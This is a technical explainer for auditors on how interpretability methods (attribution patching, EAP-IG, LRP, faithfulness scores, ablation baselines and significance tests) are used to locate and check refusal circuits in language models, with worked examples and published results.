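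Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six simple language tasks. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching on every task, and plain EAP always did worse. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's top 100 or 200 connections did not form a path from input to output. Exact patching still has an advantage on some tasks. A 2025 benchmark by Mueller and colleagues gives circuits a higher score if they preserve more of the model's performance across a range of sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports benchmark scores for GPT-2's handling of indirect objects (the "John and Mary" task), where exact patching of connections scored 2.30, EAP-IG 1.85 and EAP 1.20. The order of the methods changes with the task. On multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B, scoring whole components with integrated gradients gave 1.87, compared with 1.05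 for EAP-IG on connections.

Integrated gradients also lets researchers use measures for which the ordinary gradient is useless. One is KL divergence, which captures how much a patch changes the model's next-token probabilities. Before any patch, the KL divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so its gradient is also zero and plain attribution patching would give every component a score of 0. *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used EAP-IG with KL divergence to choose the 25,395 MLP channels mentioned earlier.

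The scores come from comparing two runs that used the same harmful prompt, followed in one run by the opening of a refusal and in the other by the opening of a compliant answer. A component may therefore score highly because it helps continue a refusal already under way, even if it has no part in the decision to refuse.

To test whether the ranking mattered, Kasliwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse more by changing either the chosen channels alone or any of the MLP output weights. On crime prompts, the restricted and unrestricted edits led the model to refuse similar shares of harmful requests (83.6% and 86.0%), but the restricted edit refused only 2.6% of harmless requests, compared with 15.4% for the unrestricted one. On hate prompts, the two edits refused 1.0% and 0.8% of harmless requests, so the ranking brought no such benefit. The crime result is encouraging, but some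 of the gain may come from changing fewer weights. Training an equally large random selection of channels would help to separate that effect from the effect of the ranking.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and passes it backwards, dividing it at each layer among the inputs that produced it. A component's relevance is its activation multiplied by a propagation coefficient:

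$$R_i = a_i\, \rho_i$$

The rules for calculating $\rho_i$ are designed to keep the total relevance the same from layer to layer. In a transformer they mostly work by treating certain quantities as constants. Attention weights and the normalisation divisor keep the values they had on that prompt, and an activation function becomes multiplication by a fixed number. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, put this coefficient in place of the gradient in attribution patching:

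$$\hat{\Delta}_c = \left(a_c^{\text{patch}} - a_c\right)^{\top} \rho_c$$

LRP still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. In the saturation example, the function turns 3 into 1, so LRP treats it as multiplication by 1/3 and correctly estimates the effect as −3 × 1/3 = −1. If *a* fell only from 3 to 2, the output would not change, but LRP would still estimate −1/3. The ordinary gradient would correctly give 0 in that case. LRP is a good approximation when the patch removes most of a component's activation, but it can be misleading when the patch makes a small change to a saturated component.

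On 100 prompt pairs from the indirect-object task, using LRP improved attribution patching most for MLP outputs. In GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for standard attribution patching and 0.956 for the LRP version. This is strong evidence for one task about names, but the result may not hold for refusal.

| Method | What it estimates | Cost per prompt pair | Result for min(*a*, 1), with *a* from 3 to 0 |
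|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | Nothing; it measures the effect | One forward pass per component, plus recording runs | −1 |
| Direct logit attribution | The effect on the output that bypasses later components | One forward pass per prompt | Not applicable |
| Attribution patching | The effect of a patch, if the margin were a straight line | Two forward passes, one backward | 0 |
| EAP-IG | The effect of patching a connection, with an averaged gradient | About five times attribution patching | −0.6 with five steps, −1 with very many |
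| LRP | The effect of a patch, with parts of the network held constant | Two forward passes, one backward | −1 |

### Finding the unreliable scores

A researcher can estimate where attribution patching is likely to fail before patching anything. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that most of the error comes from the network's response after the patched component, and that corrections based on the component alone can make matters worse. Their reliability score compares the leading error with the estimate itself:

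$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\left|\delta^{\top} H\, \delta\right|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}$$

In this formula, $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the margin, which describe how quickly the gradient changes. A score near 0 means the estimate is probably accurate, and a score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$ to the estimate removes the leading error and takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass. On Llama-3.1-8B, making this correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82%. A single correction would not fix the estimate in the saturation example, because the curve is flat at 3 and its second derivative there is also zero.

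An auditor can also test the bottom of a ranking directly. *AtP* proposes setting aside the high-scoring components and patching random groups of the others. If these groups have little effect, that puts a statistical limit on how much the ranking could have missed. This is a good check to request from a developer because it does not depend on the gradients being right.

All of the patching methods also depend on contrasting prompt pairs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid pairs in *Beyond Patching* by using what the gradients of several paraphrases have in common. The ten heads they ranked highest for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small all belonged to the known circuit. They tested the method only on GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, both tiny by current standards, and not on refusal.

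### Are repeatable rankings valid?

The rankings so far have been compared with exact patching, one component at a time. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used a more direct test, deleting the weight-matrix rows that the ranking treats as unimportant and checking whether the model still works. Each row produces one number in a layer's output, and setting the row to zero permanently switches that number off.

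They ranked the rows of five base models (three Llama models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B) in seven ways, mostly using 128 passages from Wikipedia. They then zeroed either the lowest-ranked or the highest-ranked rows and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. If a ranking is good, perplexity should stay low when the lowest-ranked rows are zeroed and rise when the highest-ranked rows are zeroed. To measure repeatability, they calculated the correlation between rankings from 8 passages and from all 128. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has a perplexity of 10.6 with no rows zeroed.

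| Ranking | Basis of the score | Repeatability | Perplexity without lowest 30% | Perplexity without highest 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Arbitrary numbers | – | 762,286 | 645,432 |
| Magnitude | Average size of the row's weights | Uses no passages | 1.05 million | 2.03 million |
| Wanda | Weight size times typical input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |
| Mean activation | Average size of the row's output | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
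| LRP | Relevance | 0.913 | 830 | 8.32 million |
| Integrated gradients | Gradient averaged over 16 steps | 0.965 | 98 | 1.40 million |
| Consensus | Average of the LRP and integrated-gradients ranks | 0.945 | 66 | 1.54 million |

The most repeatable rankings were among the least valid. Wanda gave almost the same order whichever passages it used, probably because its scores depend mainly on the weights, which are the same for every passage. Yet removing the rows it rated least important destroyed the model's performance. Magnitude, which uses no passages and so would always give the same ranking, did even worse. A developer who reports a rank correlation of 0.99 between samples has therefore shown that the method is consistent, but its ranking could still be wrong. Large changes between samples of prompts are still a problem, for reasons a later section covers.

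The most useful column is the one for the lowest-ranked rows, because removing 30% of the rows from the top of any ranking, even a random one, breaks the model. Eswar and colleagues also report the difference between the two perplexities as a "validity gap", which can be misleading. In Qwen3-8B, magnitude's gap was about 60 times that of integrated gradients, even though removing magnitude's lowest-ranked rows raised perplexity to 7.4 million, compared with 229 for integrated gradients.

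The three attribution rankings beat the other four in all five models when 30% of rows were removed, but removing the rows ranked lowest still reduced performance. Even with the consensus ranking, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight tasks fell from 67% to 39%, compared with 32% after random removal. The order could change when fewer rows were removed. In Gemma-3-12B, removing the 10% of rows ranked lowest by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity at 19, while the attribution methods raised it to between 36 and 57.

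Some of LRP's success also came from the layers it chose rather than the particular rows. Eswar and colleagues used layer-matched random controls, which remove the same number of rows from each layer but pick them at random. For integrated gradients in Llama-3.1-8B, the control had a perplexity of 1,301, against 98 for the real selection, so the choice of rows mattered. For LRP, the control had a perplexity of 459, against 830 for the real selection. Random rows in LRP's chosen layers therefore did less damage than LRP's own rows, and the same happened in Qwen3-8B. LRP had mostly found unimportant layers, which a comparison with random rows from the whole network would not have shown.

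### Inducing refusal by zeroing rows

Eswar and colleagues then applied the method to refusal in four instruction-tuned models, the three Llama sizes and Qwen3-8B. Using 64 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of five categories of harm, they scored how strongly each row pushed the refusal margin towards compliance. They favoured rows that had more of this effect on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and penalised rows that mattered for ordinary text. Zeroing the top-scoring rows should therefore make the model refuse more harmful requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows ranked highest by LRP, integrated gradients or their consensus raised refusal of hate prompts from 49% to over 80%. But using mean activation, one of the most repeatable rankings, lowered it to 12%.

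These rates are somewhat optimistic because Eswar and colleagues tried 36 combinations of settings and reported the one that produced the most refusals while staying within limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless prompts. Neighbouring settings gave rates within about 0.1–0.2 of the best.

Layer-matched controls again tested whether the choice of rows within each layer mattered. For each category, three random selections removed as many rows from each layer as the LRP selection did. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama-3.1-8B refused and its loss of accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems on which the unedited model scores 0.51.

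| Category | Rows zeroed | Refusal, LRP rows | Refusal, random rows in the same layers | Change in maths accuracy after the LRP edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | −0.22 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | −0.32 |
| Adult content | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | −0.28 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | −0.51 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | −0.51 |

The medical result has the widest margin but is weaker evidence than the result for hate. The edit had to remove a tenth of the rows, after which the model could solve none of the maths problems. The control was probably damaged even more, because it had no penalty to protect rows needed for ordinary text. A model that can barely form sentences will not write a recognisable refusal, which may explain most of the 0.003. Eswar and colleagues scored these controls only on refusal, so there is no way to tell. An auditor who asks for layer-matched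 controls should also ask for their perplexity.

This explanation is less likely to account for the whole gap on hate prompts with 2% of rows removed. The control model refused less often than the unedited model (0.274 against 0.488), and the model with the LRP-selected rows removed refused far more often. The choice of rows evidently mattered, at least for LRP in this one model, which is the only combination with published controls of this kind for refusal.

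LRP and integrated gradients both raised refusal, but they chose largely different rows. The Jaccard overlap between their top 1% of rows was only 3–6% in every model and category, compared with about 0.5% for random lists of that length. This means that about 6–11% of the rows in each list were also in the other. Neither method was consistently better. Integrated gradients did better in nine of the ten comparisons in the two smallest models, and each method did better in five of the other ten. So if two developers publish very different lists for the same model, both lists may have the reported effect, in which case neither is the only set of rows responsible.

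The edited models also refused many more harmless requests, although the main test hardly showed it. After the LRP edit for crime, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 0.8% of the matched harmless prompts, but it refused 88% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful. Across the edits based on attribution, over-refusal on this benchmark rose from about 30% to 57–88%, and in Qwen3-8B from 60% to as much as 100%. The edits seem to have made the models refuse whatever resembled a harmful request, which counts against specificity even where the layer-matched controls support it.

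### What an auditor may infer from the edit

Eswar and colleagues call the zeroed rows "sufficient" for refusal, meaning that zeroing them induces it. This differs from the earlier sense, in which a circuit is sufficient if it produces refusal without the rest of the model. Here the zeroed rows produce nothing, and the rest of the model produces the refusals.

The car example shows the difference. On "clean", head A adds 1 to the margin and "everything else" subtracts 3, so the model complies. Zeroing "everything else" leaves a margin of +1, and the model refuses to explain how to wash a car. "Everything else" was suppressing refusal, and the signal for refusal comes from head A. The edit also caused an over-refusal, much like those on OR-Bench-Hard.

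An auditor may therefore conclude that the selected rows influence refusal in the tested models, and that for hate prompts in Llama-3.1-8B they do so more than random rows at the same depth. This does not show that the unedited model needs these rows to refuse. Eswar and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the rows are necessary or unique, and they note that claiming to have found the mechanism would require stronger evidence. If a developer cites an edit of this kind as proof of where refusal is located, the auditor should ask how ablating the listed components affects ordinary refusals.

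Checking a ranked list by exact patching takes little compute. Suppose a developer lists 20 heads in Qwen3-8B. Patching each of them and 20 random heads from the same layers on 100 prompt pairs takes 4,000 runs. Patching 50 random groups of unlisted heads on the same pairs, to look for anything the ranking missed, takes another 5,000. The total is less than a tenth of the runs needed to patch every head.

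## Scoring a circuit's faithfulness

A ranking becomes a circuit when the developer sets a cut-off and keeps everything above it. The developer then ablates the rest of the model and measures how much of the behaviour remains. The result is the circuit's faithfulness, which is often the only number in a summary of the finding. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, use the normalised form:

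$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the refusal margin. Its value is $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ with every component ablated, and $m(C)$ with every component outside the circuit $C$ ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model.

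Suppose a developer claims that head A is the whole refusal circuit in the car example, and ablates every other component by replacing its value with the one from "clean". On "steal", the full model has a margin of +3 and the fully ablated model has −2. With only head A intact, the margin is 5 + 0 − 3 = +2, so the faithfulness is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. If the developer instead sets the other components to zero, the full model still has a margin of +3, the fully ablated model has 0 and head A alone gives +5. The faithfulness is then 5/3, or about 1.67, which exceeds 1 because zero ablation also removes the components that were lowering the margin.

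### What replaces the rest of the model

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed how much such choices matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They also rescored the hand-traced circuit for the "John and Mary" task, which its discoverers had scored at 87%. Ablating with activations from another prompt (resampling) instead of averages lowered the score. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it, and the version that best matched the original claim gave a median score well above 100%.

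*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed the problem by scoring four circuits for the same task in GPT-2 Small under three kinds of ablation. One of these, optimal ablation, uses constants trained to keep the ablated model's output close to the original.

| How the circuit was found | Size | Averages | Resampled | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
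| ACDC (patches connections one by one) | 402 connections | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning (learns which connections to drop) | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

*From Trait Vectors to Circuits* calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference between the two endpoints. By that standard, the hand-traced circuit passes with mean or optimal ablation but fails with resample ablation. A developer could therefore try all three methods and report only one that gives the result they want.

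No single ablation is correct, because the choice of ablation partly determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the circuit has to include the connection, whereas resampling preserves the information and the circuit can leave the connection out. Three search algorithms had appeared to miss part of the true circuit, but all three recovered it perfectly once the search and the definition of the true circuit used the same ablation.

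For refusal, patching in values from a matched harmless request tests the components that distinguish "steal" from "clean". Zero ablation also tests whatever the model needs to write English and behave like an assistant. Patching is usually closer to what an auditor wants to know, but its score depends on how well the developer matched the prompts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, and reruns its main experiments with averages instead to check whether the findings hold. An auditor could reasonably ask any developer to do the same.

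### Connections, outputs and baselines

Ablating nodes rather than connections can raise or lower the score. Miller and colleagues got higher scores by ablating connections, but keeping whole nodes can also inflate a score because it keeps all of their connections. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit at the level at which the developer describes it, so a test of a claim about connections should ablate connections.

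A faithfulness score depends on both the ablation method and the output measured. Miller and colleagues studied a circuit that helps a model recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they set every component to its average, the model was right about a third of the time, as if guessing. When they used activations from an athlete in a different sport instead, it was never right. This changed the fully ablated baseline in the formula from 33% to 0%, although the circuit was the same. Other papers, such as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), measure KL divergence, where lower is better and 0 is perfect, so their scores can't be compared directly with a faithfulness of 0.9.

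Some papers don't subtract a baseline. The original 87% was the ablated model's preference for the right name divided by the full model's. In the car example, that method would score head A at 2/3, or 0.67, instead of 0.8.

The baseline can also fail to match the circuit run. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores sets of MLP neurons that help with arithmetic. Its baseline replaces every attention head and every MLP neuron with an average, but its circuit run leaves all the heads and the neurons in the first 16 layers untouched. A circuit with no neurons could therefore score well above 0. An auditor can catch this by asking for the score of the empty circuit.

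Refusal studies do not always use a harmless prompt as the baseline. When *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* looks for the components that rebuild the refusal direction, it uses the same harmful prompt with that direction removed throughout the model. A high score then means that the circuit restores the direction. The paper calls this circuit a "reconstruction circuit" and does not assume that the model normally uses it to get from a harmful request to a refusal.

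### Averaging over prompts

Even with all these choices fixed, two developers can get different scores from the same measurements. Suppose they test a circuit on three prompts.

| Prompt | Full model minus ablated | Circuit minus ablated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **8.2** | **6.8** | **0.83** |

The first developer divides the totals and reports 0.83, while the second averages the three ratios and reports 1.2. Prompt 3 accounts for more than half of the second figure but hardly affects the first, because the full model barely differs from the ablated one on that prompt. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores than dividing the averages in the "John and Mary" circuit.

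Dividing totals is more stable, but it lets errors cancel. If the full model's differences are 4 and 4 and the circuit's are 8 and 0, the ratio of totals is a perfect 1. Scores do vary this widely in practice. For the "John and Mary" circuit, the middle half of the prompt scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

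Small denominators become more common when researchers move beyond simple tasks. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looked for circuits that each explain a small Llama model's answer to one question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The metric was the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and the baseline was the model's own result on a corrupted version of the question.

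| Question | Full model | Baseline | Circuit | Normalised faithfulness | Bounded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 2 the model did better on the corrupted question than on the real one. The denominator was therefore negative, and a circuit that did worse than both received a score above 1. The last column is Wu and Barez's remedy, which measures the distance from the full model and never leaves the range from 0 to 1:

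$$\text{NDF}(C) = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{m(M) - m(C)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}\right|,\; 1\right)$$

In the three-prompt example this gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0, with an average of 0.53. The three scoring methods therefore give 0.83, 1.2 and 0.53 for the same measurements. The bounded score is the most conservative of the three, but it discards information, because question 1, where the circuit was more accurate than the model, and question 3, where it favoured the wrong answers, both score 0.

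The software library presented in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) keeps negative scores, marks a score invalid if the denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign, and reports each kind of ablation separately. If a developer applies the validity rule prompt by prompt, they should report how many prompts were discarded. In a refusal study, the discarded prompts should especially interest an auditor, because they would often be prompts that the model only just refuses, or pairs in which it treats the harmful and harmless versions almost alike.

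### Scores across circuit sizes

A circuit that contains the whole model always scores 1, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. In the earlier table, EAP-IG's good scores came from a circuit with a fifth of GPT-2 Small's connections, because Zhang and colleagues chose the smallest tested size that reached 0.85 on validation prompts. Wu and Barez report circuits that use 1.3% of the model's connections and recover about 60% of its performance on an MMLU question. It isn't obvious which result is better.

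Mueller and colleagues avoid picking one size. They measure faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the curve in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - F(C_k)\right| dk$$

$C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is perfect. CPR is suited to finding components that help the model do the task, while CMD is suited to explaining everything the model does, including the components that work against the task. Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7, while EAP-IG scores between 0.01 and 0.04 on the "John and Mary" task in four models.

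CPR rewards overshoot, where a circuit prefers the right answer more strongly than the full model does, while CMD penalises it. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD is unfair to methods that correctly find components with a negative effect, since including them lowers the circuit's score, and moves its CMD results to an appendix. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), by contrast, reports CMD for its comparison on the benchmark. CMD seems the better choice for a safety audit, because components that push towards compliance are part of why a model sometimes fails to refuse, and a circuit that leaves them out will look safer than the model.

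A method's CPR and CMD scores may describe different circuits. Arad and colleagues report that EAP-IG has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on the "John and Mary" task in Gemma-2. If the average faithfulness (CPR) is 3.20, the average distance from 1 (CMD) must be at least 2.2, so a single set of circuits cannot have both scores. Presumably the CPR circuits keep only helpful components, while the CMD circuits also keep harmful ones. A developer who quotes both scores should say whether they come from the same circuits.

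Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods in the benchmark's 2025 shared task, which invited researchers to improve on these scores. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that the entry with the best CPR averaged the rankings of four existing methods. Its CPR on GPT-2's "John and Mary" task was 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching, but both values are so far above 1 that the increase made the circuits less like the model. Another team discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples of prompts. This gave some of the best CMD scores, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B its CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. A third method scored 0.02 in GPT-2 and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5 on the same task. The shared task made methods easier to compare, but a method's results on one model evidently predict its results on another poorly, and none of the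 tasks involved refusal.

Both measures also give little weight to small circuits. Half of the total comes from circuits with 50–100% of the connections and only a tenth from circuits with less than 10%, although claims about refusal usually concern circuits with less than 1%. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) therefore averages over sizes on a logarithmic scale and gives no credit above 1. The paper compares two rankings for subject–verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B. One recovers the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while the other recovers nothing until about 1% of the components are included and then overshoots.

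| Summary (higher is better) | Early ranking | Late, overshooting ranking |
|---|---|---|
| CPR | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| 1 − CMD | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Logarithmic average | 0.76 | 0.59 |

The late ranking scores better than the early one on both of the benchmark's measures, but worse on the logarithmic average. The choice of measure can matter a great deal. Across twelve combinations of model and task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method had a total 1 − CMD of 9.1, against 1.0 for a rival with a higher CPR. They have an interest in a measure that favours their own method, but the rival still scored better on the logarithmic average of faithfulness. (They also propose a measure of removal, called "kill", which belongs with tests of necessity.) An auditor can handle this most simply by asking for the whole faithfulness curve.

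### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit can have high faithfulness and still fail to reproduce the model's errors. GPT-2 Small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit that always chose the right one would agree with it 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured agreement separately on the prompts the model got right and those it got wrong. Under mean ablation, the hand-traced circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers, but only 15.2% of its errors. EAP-IG's much larger circuit matched 41.7% of the errors.

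The rarity of errors does not fully explain why circuits keep a model's right answers more often than its wrong ones. Gemma-2 was wrong on 38.4% of the difficult science questions used to find one circuit. With 1% of the model's connections, that circuit kept 80.3% of the right answers and 54.4% of the wrong ones. Part of the gap arises because models tend to be wrong on close calls, where any small disturbance can change the answer. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers given with similar confidence, the gap disappeared in one Llama-3.1-8B circuit but remained in the "John and Mary" task.

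Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the hand-traced circuit had left out. On fresh prompts, adding 63 combinations of head and token position raised the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Random additions of the same structure reproduced 17–41% of the errors. The added heads often carried information about the object being handed over, which should have no bearing on who receives it. When the researchers made these heads supply the word "snack" in place of the real object, the circuit switched back to the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original circuit had therefore missed much of what causes the model's errors, although it accounted well for the correct answers.

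A safety auditor most needs to understand a model's failures, which for refusal are the harmful requests it answers and the harmless ones it refuses. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, the circuit refused 61 of 64 harmful prompts and the full model refused 60, but the two may have failed on different prompts. The circuit could have refused all four prompts that the model answered and answered three others. To rule this out, the developer would have to publish the results for each prompt.

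### Could the score arise by chance?

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced informal judgements of whether a circuit's score is good with statistical tests. They applied three strict tests to four circuits from the literature and two circuits built into a model by hand.

| Test | What an ideal circuit should do | Literature circuits that passed |
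|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Outscore the full model on about half the prompts, and do worse on the other half | None |
| Independence | Leave the rest of the model with a performance unrelated to the original's | Induction (repeating earlier text) |
| Minimality | Contain no connection that matters as little as a randomly added one | Induction, docstring completion |

Both artificial circuits passed all three tests, while the "John and Mary" circuit and a circuit for comparing years failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove 20% of the connections from two of the circuits with little effect.

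The null hypothesis in these tests is that the circuit meets the ideal, and this assumption stands unless the data contradict it. A circuit therefore passes if there is too little data to show that it fails. If a developer tests equivalence on ten prompts, the circuit will probably pass, so the number of prompts matters as much as the result.

A more flexible test compares the circuit with random circuits, usually of the same size. The null hypothesis might be that the circuit beats no more than 90% of them. If that were true, the chance of beating 29 out of 29 random circuits would be at most 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so 29 wins would reject it at the usual 5% level. Three wins out of three would not even show that the circuit beats more than half of all random circuits, because a circuit that beats exactly half would win all three comparisons one time in eight. A very wide margin over three random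 circuits is still informative, but this test counts only wins. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random ones, and every circuit beat all 100. By the same calculation, each result supports the claim that the circuit beats more than 97% of random circuits.

Outscoring random circuits is a low bar, because most random sets of connections do almost nothing. The comparison also favours the developer's circuit, because the developer searched thousands of candidates and chose one that scored well, while each random circuit got one try. Scoring the circuits on separate test prompts removes much of this advantage. A selection-matched null addresses it directly by repeating the whole search on data that should contain nothing to find.

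Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, used one to check a set of attention heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model. The heads appeared to carry the effect of how often two symbols occurred in a prompt. In each of 99 trials, they took every matched pair of prompts and swapped its "high count" and "low count" labels with a probability of one half. They then reran everything, from ranking the heads to choosing the final set and scoring it. If $c$ of the $B$ trials score at least as well as the real search, then

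$$p = \frac{1 + c}{B + 1}$$

No trial did, so $p$ = 1/100, the lowest value that 99 trials can give. Li and colleagues could run this test for only one of their four types of prompt, because the other three repeated a single pair and so had too few distinct pairs to swap. They say the result rejects the null but does not show that the mechanism is unique.

A refusal study could swap "harmful" and "harmless" in the same way, but the test would be easier to pass than it sounds. The score that Li and colleagues use can never exceed the average difference between the two groups of prompts, and random swaps shrink that difference towards zero. Refusal differs so much between harmful and harmless prompts that even a mediocre set of heads would probably beat every swapped trial. The test protects well against finding a circuit in noise, but is weaker evidence that the search found the right heads.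 An auditor should also compare the chosen heads with random heads from the same layers, as Li and colleagues did. Ablating their chosen heads removed 66–92% of the effect, depending on the type of prompt, while ablating random heads removed 2–7%.

### Attribution graphs and replacement models

Some findings come as attribution graphs, which trace a single answer back to the prompt through interpretable features. The best-known method, Circuit Tracing (2025), trains a second set of components to imitate the model's MLPs and draws the graph on this replacement model. The graph can therefore describe the replacement accurately but the real model badly. Wu and Barez note that replacements often fail to reconstruct the original activations and may not work the same way, so they look for circuits in the model itself.

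The method adds "error nodes" to supply whatever the replacement failed to reproduce, so that the replacement gives the right output on the chosen prompt. These nodes have no interpretation, and two scores measure how much the graph depends on them. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs all the way from the prompt through interpretable features. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that does not come from errors, giving more weight to influential nodes.

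Suppose a refusal gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from errors, and that feature gets 80% of its own input from the word "steal" and 20% from errors. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two scores can differ more in longer chains, so a developer should say which one it is reporting.

Neither score measures faithfulness in the earlier sense, because neither involves ablating anything in the original model. The method also copies the attention patterns from the original run, so the graph cannot explain why a head attended to "steal". To test whether the graph is faithful to the real model, the developer has to change the corresponding activations in that model and check that the refusal margin moves as the graph predicts.

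### What a score of 0.9 means

If a developer reports a faithfulness of 0.9 for a refusal circuit, then on the tested prompts and with the chosen ablation, the circuit restores an average of nine tenths of the difference between the ablated and the full model. This is evidence for one kind of sufficiency, and it is stronger evidence if the circuit is small and the random controls score near 0.

A circuit that scores 0.9 can refuse more or less than 90% of the prompts the model refuses. On "steal", where the margin is +3 for the full model and −2 after full ablation, a score of 0.9 gives a margin of −2 + 0.9 × 5 = +2.5, so the circuit refuses. Even a score of 0.5 would be enough. But if the model only just refuses a prompt, with a margin of +0.3, and full ablation lowers the margin to −4.7, the same score of 0.9 gives −4.7 + 0.9 × 5 = −0.2, and the circuit complies. A circuit could therefore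 score 0.9 on every prompt and still comply with all the prompts that the model only just refuses.

The score also doesn't show that the model needs the circuit, since components outside it may be able to do the same job. An auditor can settle many of the other questions by asking for the three numbers behind the score on each prompt: the margins of the full model, the circuit and the fully ablated model. For 100 prompts this is a table of 300 numbers, which the developer must already have. The auditor can use it to recompute the score under any method of averaging, see which prompts have tiny denominators, and count how often the circuit's margin and the full model's margin have opposite signs.

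## Testing necessity and sufficiency separately

Testing whether a circuit is necessary for the model's behaviour takes a separate experiment from testing its faithfulness, because a circuit can pass one test and fail the other.

Suppose two components, A and B, each have a value of 1 on a harmful prompt and 0 on a matched harmless one. In an "either-one" model, one active component is enough for refusal, and the margin is −2 + 5 × max(A, B). In a "both-needed" model, the margin is −2 + 5 × min(A, B). Both models have a margin of +3 on the harmful prompt and −2 on the harmless one, so an auditor can't tell the models apart by their answers.

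Patching A's value from the harmless prompt into the harmful prompt stops the refusal only in the model that needs both components to refuse. Patching A's value from the harmful prompt into the harmless prompt causes a refusal only in the model where either component is enough. Each combination of results supports a different claim about whether A is necessary or sufficient for refusal.

| Ablate A on the harmful prompt | Patch A into the harmless prompt | What a developer may write about these prompts |
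|---|---|---|
| Refusal stops | Refusal starts | A is necessary for refusal and sufficient to trigger it |
| Refusal stops | No refusal | A is necessary, but cannot trigger refusal without other components |
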